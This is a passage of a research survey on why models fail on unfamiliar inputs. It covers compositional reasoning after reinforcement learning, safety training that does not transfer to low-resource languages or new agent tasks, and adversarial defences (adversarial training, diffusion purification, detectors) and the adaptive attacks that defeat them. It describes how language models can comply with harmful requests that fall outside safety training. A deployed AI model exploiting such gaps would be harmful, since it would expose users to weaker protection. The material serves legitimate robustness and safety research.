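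The same study suggests that a little coverage can be enough. Some word problems used a second setting, with different objects but the same arithmetic. When this setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning failed to carry the models' skills over to it. When the setting made up 1%, reinforcement learning succeeded, even for problems with 20 operations, although the pretraining examples in that setting had only two.

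Some practice with combined problems also helps larger models considerably. *Composition-RL* (2026) compared reinforcement learning on ordinary problems with reinforcement learning that included problems made of two linked parts. Including the linked problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

In 2025 studies, models did worse on problems that need a new strategy. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning strengthened separate mathematical skills, but models rarely combined them and almost never found a qualitatively new approach. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models that wrote simulations of bouncing objects did combine skills, perhaps because program modules fit together more easily than steps of a proof. They still scored near zero on new kinds of motion. These results apply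 to particular models and training runs and don't establish a limit on what later systems can do. In *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, where the pretraining data were fully known, models trained with reinforcement learning solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts.

### Situations that safety training did not cover

An input can be familiar from pretraining but off-distribution for later training. *Jailbroken* (2023) calls this "mismatched generalization" and proposes it as one reason safety training fails. Pretraining gives a model abilities across a very wide range of text. Developers then use a much smaller and narrower set of examples to teach it to refuse harmful requests. If the abilities carry over to a new situation but the refusals don't, the model can understand a harmful request and comply with it.

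The sparse-coverage hypothesis does not explain every failure. *Jailbroken* gives a second cause, a conflict between the goals of helpfulness and safety, which could produce harmful answers even in situations that safety training covered well. A reward model with gaps in its own coverage could also reward the wrong behaviour during safety training.

Languages offer a fairly direct test of sparse coverage because the amount of text differs so much between them. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports results for models that received safety training only in languages with plenty of data. On one multilingual set of harmful requests, one model failed 1.2% of the time and another of similar size failed 5.9% of the time, so the gap depends on the model as well as the data. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, studied the internal activity that accompanies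 refusal in one model. What the model had learned in well-covered languages carried over broadly, but the pattern was much less reliable in the languages with the weakest safety behaviour. Ivanova warns that people who speak the least-covered languages may have weaker protection.

A few training examples can make a large difference to the safety of agents that operate a computer. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) trained an agent on a mixture of ordinary tasks, tasks with risks to handle, and 81 examples of outright refusal. The agent avoided 66.3% of attacks in a safety test. Without the 81 refusals, the figure was 13.0%. With only ordinary tasks, which don't show an agent when to stop, it was 6.7%.

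More examples may close the gap more slowly than hoped. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behaviour is inherently harder to extend to new tasks because the right action changes more abruptly from one task to the next. They prove this for a class of control problems using the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. Suppose tasks lie along a line, with training examples a distance s apart, and a model copies the nearest example. Its error can be as large as L·s/2, so if safety makes L five times larger, the same accuracy requires five times as many examples.

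Slutzky and colleagues tested the idea by training agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety. The agents included a simulated quadcopter and a language model that handled customer records. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher was considerably harder to imitate on new ones. If safety transfers worse even when both teachers demonstrate the training tasks, narrow data cannot be the whole explanation.

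Safety training does transfer in some cases. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), agents learned to stay within an overall allowance on their actions, even though exceeding it would have been profitable. They also committed fewer violations when the wording or scenario changed, and when each account had its own allowance, which was a rule they had not seen in training. All of these rules set an explicit allowance, which probably made transfer easier than it would be to a different kind of risk. The agents made use of a larger allowance when they had one, so they had not simply become more cautious overall.

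## Remedies and what their results show about the cause

If models err under attack because they have no training data around real inputs, it should help to add data there, to move each input back to the data before classifying it, or to reject inputs unlike the data. Researchers developed these remedies mainly to protect image classifiers, but how well they work is also evidence about the cause.

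That evidence depends on how strong the attacks were. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) reports that many defences proved ineffective against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design their attack around it. The public leaderboard RobustBench therefore runs the same set of attacks, AutoAttack, on every model, and also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. The model MeanSparse, for example, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack tailored to it lowered this to 73.10%.

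### Training on the worst nearby inputs

Adversarial training looks for the parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

where f_θ is the classifier, L the loss, and E the average over images x with labels y. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit on δ is again 8/255. To approximate the inner maximum, the algorithm attacks each training image, typically with ten steps of projected gradient descent. It then takes an ordinary training step on the attacked images with their original labels. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the cost of such a step at nine times that of an ordinary one.

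In effect, the method adds labelled data close to the training images, at the points where the current model does worst. Random points would help far less, as training on random noise with CEDA showed.

An undefended CIFAR-10 network scores 0% on RobustBench. The table shows results for adversarial training with different kinds of added data. The first four networks use the same 70-layer WideResNet architecture.

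| Layers | Added training images | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 70 | Extra real photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 70 | 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 70 | 50 million images from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 94 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row is the model of Bartoldson and colleagues, which led the leaderboard in April 2026. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks it first. On ImageNet, where the limit is 4/255, the best model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 59.68%. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports 71.0% for a model with a billion parameters trained on a billion images, but RobustBench's table does not include that model.

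The rows differ in training recipe as well as in data, but the gain from generated images is large. These images resemble ordinary photographs, so they add data along the manifold, and the attack step then adds data around each image. Under the missing-data account, this should help, because the codimension calculation implies that robustness requires dense coverage. The gain doesn't rule out non-robust features as a cause, since a learner may also need many examples to find the patterns that a small perturbation cannot reverse.

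### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The accounts differ more clearly about accuracy on inputs that haven't been attacked. With enough data, making a model robust should no longer reduce this accuracy, unless fragile patterns carry information that robust ones don't.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The table gives the adversarially trained models' average shortfall in accuracy on unaltered images, in percentage points.

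| Images and perturbation limit | Behind the best ordinary model | Behind an ordinary model of the same or similar architecture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 norm 0.5 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ norm 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| ImageNet, L∞ norm 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ norm 8/255 | 29.5 | 17.5 |

Limited training data could explain why the shortfall is larger on CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. But CIFAR-100's hundred classes also require finer distinctions, which may depend more on fragile patterns.

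The effect of added data within CIFAR-10 is more informative. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 85.29% to 93.25% between the first and fourth rows of the earlier table. Bunzel's reference accuracy for an ordinary network of similar architecture is 95.34%, so the gap shrank from about ten points to two. Most of the lost accuracy on this dataset therefore seems to come from a shortage of data. The comparison favors the robust network, however, because the ordinary one had no generated images to learn from. Of 184 robust models that Bunzel could match by architecture, only two beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

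### Images that people also misread

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more data and larger networks would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images and fitted the loss with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how large N and D became. The other letters are fitted constants, and B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. The fit predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with an unlimited supply of perfect images. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the processors then in use for AI.

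To find out why the predicted limit is below 100%, they looked at the 2,629 test images on which their best model failed under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled them. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. More than a quarter of the images (727) were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network, for example because a horse had come to look like another animal.

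These images don't meet the definition of an adversarial example because their true label has changed. Without them, the model's robust accuracy is 79.49% instead of 73.71%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full set of attacked images, very close to the limit their formula predicts.

If both figures are right, the errors that remain at the limit are mostly cases where the picture really has changed, and adversarial training with enough data could in principle remove the rest. This would count against the view that small adversarial perturbations are unavoidable. But the prediction extends the fitted curve to hundreds of millions of times the computation used for the record model. The human figure assumes that people would correctly label every image the network got right, and the attack was designed to fool the network, not people.

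Preliminary results in the same study suggest that the attacks used in training can also produce invalid images, whose labels are wrong. Training on these images may reduce a network's accuracy on ordinary images even if no useful pattern is fragile.

### Perturbations that training did not include

If adversarial training works by adding data, its protection should fade for perturbations unlike those it added. Some protection should carry over to other norms, because the sets of perturbations they permit overlap. An L2 perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over a small colour photograph changes each pixel value by 0.009, within the L∞ limit of 0.031. Only L2 perturbations concentrated on a few pixels exceed that limit. Wang reports that training at a larger scale improved on the previous best L∞-trained models by about 14 points under L2 attacks and 13 under L1 attacks. Much less protection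 carries over to attacks that change the image more while keeping it plausible, such as the latent attacks of Xiao and colleagues.

Adversarially trained networks show mixed results on blur, fog and other ordinary corruptions. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, one L∞-trained network on RobustBench scores 82.82%, compared with 73.46% for an ordinary network. The robust network is larger and had extra data, but a robust network without extra data still scores 76.78%. On corrupted ImageNet images, an L∞-trained network scores 36.09% and an ordinary one 39.48%. The robust network is also less accurate on clean images, and the two keep almost the same share of their clean accuracy, 53% for the robust network and 51% for the ordinary one.

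Larger models generally make fewer errors on unfamiliar images. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded about 13 percentage points less often for each tenfold increase in parameter count. The attacks were random perturbations, masks and corruptions, made without searching for inputs that fool the model, so the trend may not extend to adversarial examples.

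The fading protection fits equally well with the idea that adversarial training supplies missing data locally and with the idea that networks rely on non-robust features. It fits the second idea because whether a feature is robust depends on which perturbations are allowed. A network can learn to ignore patterns that small pixel changes reverse and still rely on patterns that a larger change in style or shape would reverse.

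### Returning inputs to the data

Purification cleans a classifier's input without changing the classifier. *Keep It Real* (2025) says such methods aim to project adversarial examples back onto the manifold of natural images. Purification therefore tests the off-manifold explanation more specifically than adversarial training does. If the errors lie off the manifold and the projection works, an ordinary classifier should be enough.

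Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced a method called DiffPure, which works in three steps.

1. It scales the attacked image x_a down slightly and adds Gaussian noise ε, giving √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · ε. The number α is between 0 and 1, and a smaller α means more noise.
2. A diffusion model removes the noise gradually, moving the image at each step towards regions where natural images are more common.
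3. An ordinary classifier labels the result.

Neither the diffusion model nor the classifier needs to be trained on adversarial examples. The amount of noise is a compromise, since too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much destroys the picture's content.

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise can only bring the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. The same is true of any two distributions, including photographs of cats and photographs of dogs, so the theorem does not show that noise removes the perturbation before it removes the features that distinguish a cat from a dog. They also bound the distance between the purified image and the original. This bound equals the length of the perturbation when no noise is added and grows with the noise, so it does not show that purification helps either, and the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

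On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, the first 100 steps of a common 1,000-step noise schedule add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. An attacker may change each value by up to 0.063 on this scale, so the noise hides the perturbation at any single pixel. Along the perturbation's own direction, however, the perturbation is about ten times the noise's standard deviation. The noisy image therefore still contains the attack, and the diffusion model has to remove it as something that natural images do not contain.

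In the first results, Nie and colleagues reported robust accuracy up to 5.44 points higher than the best adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet.

### What stronger attacks left of purification

To attack a purified classifier with gradient descent, an attacker needs the gradient through both the purifier and the classifier. Denoising can take hundreds of steps, and storing them all takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues instead reconstructed the gradient by solving a second equation (the adjoint method), which introduces numerical errors. Other researchers used BPDA, which runs the purifier normally but treats its output as equal to its input when computing the gradient.

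*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why BPDA is weak against diffusion purifiers. Blurring and JPEG compression barely alter a clean image, so treating them as if they did nothing is a fair approximation. Diffusion purifiers change even clean images considerably, so the approximate gradient is misleading.

In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) computed the gradients directly. Where memory ran out, they used a version of the purifier with fewer denoising steps. They also averaged gradients over 20 random runs, because the purifier adds different noise each time. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255. The earlier attack is the adjoint method for DiffPure and BPDA for the others. DISCO is a purifier that does not use diffusion.

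| Purifier | Under the earlier attack | Under the attack of Lee and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO | 47.18% | 0.00% |

SODEF, another defence in the study, slightly reduced accuracy under attack, to 49.28% from 53.69% for the underlying classifier alone. The standard AutoAttack left DiffPure's accuracy at 63.60%, so it would have missed much of that defence's weakness. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites another re-evaluation with a similar figure for diffusion purification, 45.83%.

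Even 46.84% is high for a system whose classifier had no adversarial training, and it is some evidence that many successful perturbations contain something a model of natural images can distinguish from natural image content. But the purifier's randomness also makes attacks harder, whether or not the image returns to the manifold. *Shared Vulnerabilities* found that purification rarely restores the classifier's original response and mostly smooths the effect of a perturbation into a consistent direction.

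An ideal projection should do much better. A random perturbation with the usual maximum L2 norm of 1.74 has about 8% of its length along a 20-dimensional manifold, so projection would leave only about 0.14. An attacker who knows about the projection would instead try to put as much of the perturbation as possible along the manifold. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether it is low because such on-manifold attacks work well on photographs or because the purifier is a poor projection, since it is itself a learned model that an attacker can push into error.

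Attacks that make more natural-looking changes can defeat diffusion purification. *TARO* (2026) tested DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by perceptual similarity instead of a pixel norm. DiffPure with a newer diffusion model scored 0.0% on a sample of 64 images, while *TARO*'s own purification method was substantially more robust. The off-manifold account predicts that a purifier will miss changes that resemble natural variation, but it does not predict that such changes will fool the classifier so easily. Without a fixed pixel limit, some of these changes may also be larger than those in the other tests.

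Clean-up methods that need less computation can fail simply because the attacker knows about them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that read web-shop pages. JPEG compression gave 40.0% accuracy against attackers who did not know about it and 8.3% against those who did. Adding noise gave 39.6% and 12.1%. The test used only 60 pages, but the drops are large.

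### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

A system could also leave the input as it is and decline to answer when it looks strange. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, based a detector on the assumption that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. For an input x that the network assigns to class t, they compute

K(x) = Σ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²),

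summed over the training examples x_i of class t. Here φ(x) is the activity of the last hidden layer, and σ sets how near an example must be to count. A low K means that the network's internal picture of x is unlike its picture of the class. As a second signal, they ran the network 50 times with random units switched off and measured how much the output varied.

During attacks on handwritten digits, K fell for the true class and rose for the wrong one, and the two values usually crossed near the point where the prediction changed. A detector that combined both signals had an area under the ROC curve of 85% to 93% across several tasks. This area is the probability that the detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random ordinary or noisy one.

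The attacks in these tests ignored the detector. An attacker who knows about it can search for the perturbation δ that minimises

L(f(x + δ), t) − c · ln K(x + δ),

where c sets the importance of looking familiar. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten detectors, including this one, by building new loss functions in this general way. They concluded that the properties researchers had taken to be typical of adversarial examples were not inherent to them.

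This is weaker evidence against the off-manifold account than it may seem, because K measures density among the network's features, not among images. If the last hidden layer has 128 units, an attacker can match all 128 activations of a real example and still have about 2,944 of the 3,072 pixel directions free. An image can therefore be far from the manifold in pixel space while its features look normal. The result does show that a classifier's own features can't be relied on to detect inputs that are far from the data.

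### When foreign images look more likely

A detector can avoid the classifier's features by using a generative model that assigns a probability density to the image itself. Nalisnick and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. They traced this largely to the pixel values of the house numbers, which have a similar average but vary less.

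A Gaussian distribution shows how this can happen. Suppose that familiar images have 3,072 independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and that foreign images have the same mean but a variance of 0.5. The log density of x is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, so its average is 768 higher for the foreign images, even though the density model is exactly right. The point with the highest density is the origin, a featureless average image that almost never appears in a sample. Samples lie in a shell around it, where the density is lower but the volume is far greater.

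In this example, a detector could refuse images with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. It would easily catch the foreign images, since the log density of familiar images varies by only about 39 around its average. But density is a single number, and an attacker can adjust an image until its density is typical. The foreign images still meet the definition of off-distribution inputs despite their high density, because the region where they lie contains almost none of the familiar distribution's probability, so samples almost never occur there.

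The off-manifold account does better where the true density is known, as in the synthetic digits of Gal and Smith. Nobody knows the true density of real photographs, and detectors make many mistakes on them even without an attacker, as Müller and Hein found with confidence thresholds.

### When detection can be learned at all

Some of these mistakes are unavoidable for a detector trained only on familiar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of all inputs in use are foreign. In one world the foreign inputs all fall in the upper half of the interval, and in another they all fall in the lower half. A detector designed for one of these worlds could refuse every input in the half containing the foreign inputs and be wrong 25% of the time. But the training data are identical in both worlds, so the learned rule must be the same in both. Any such rule has error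 rates that add up to 100% across the two worlds, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, prove that no algorithm can learn to detect foreign inputs in several broad settings, including ones where foreign and familiar inputs may overlap. They also prove that learning is possible under certain restrictions on the distributions that can occur, given a suitable set of candidate rules. Detection can therefore work for some kinds of foreign input, such as house numbers among photographs of animals, without working for all kinds.

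An attacker's inputs are harder to detect than inputs from a different dataset, because the attacker can study the detector before choosing them. Like the classifier, a learned detector has regions of input space that its training data do not constrain, and a search can find them. The off-distribution account predicts this failure, but so does any account in which searching against a learned function exposes its errors. The failure of detectors is therefore weak evidence for one account over another.
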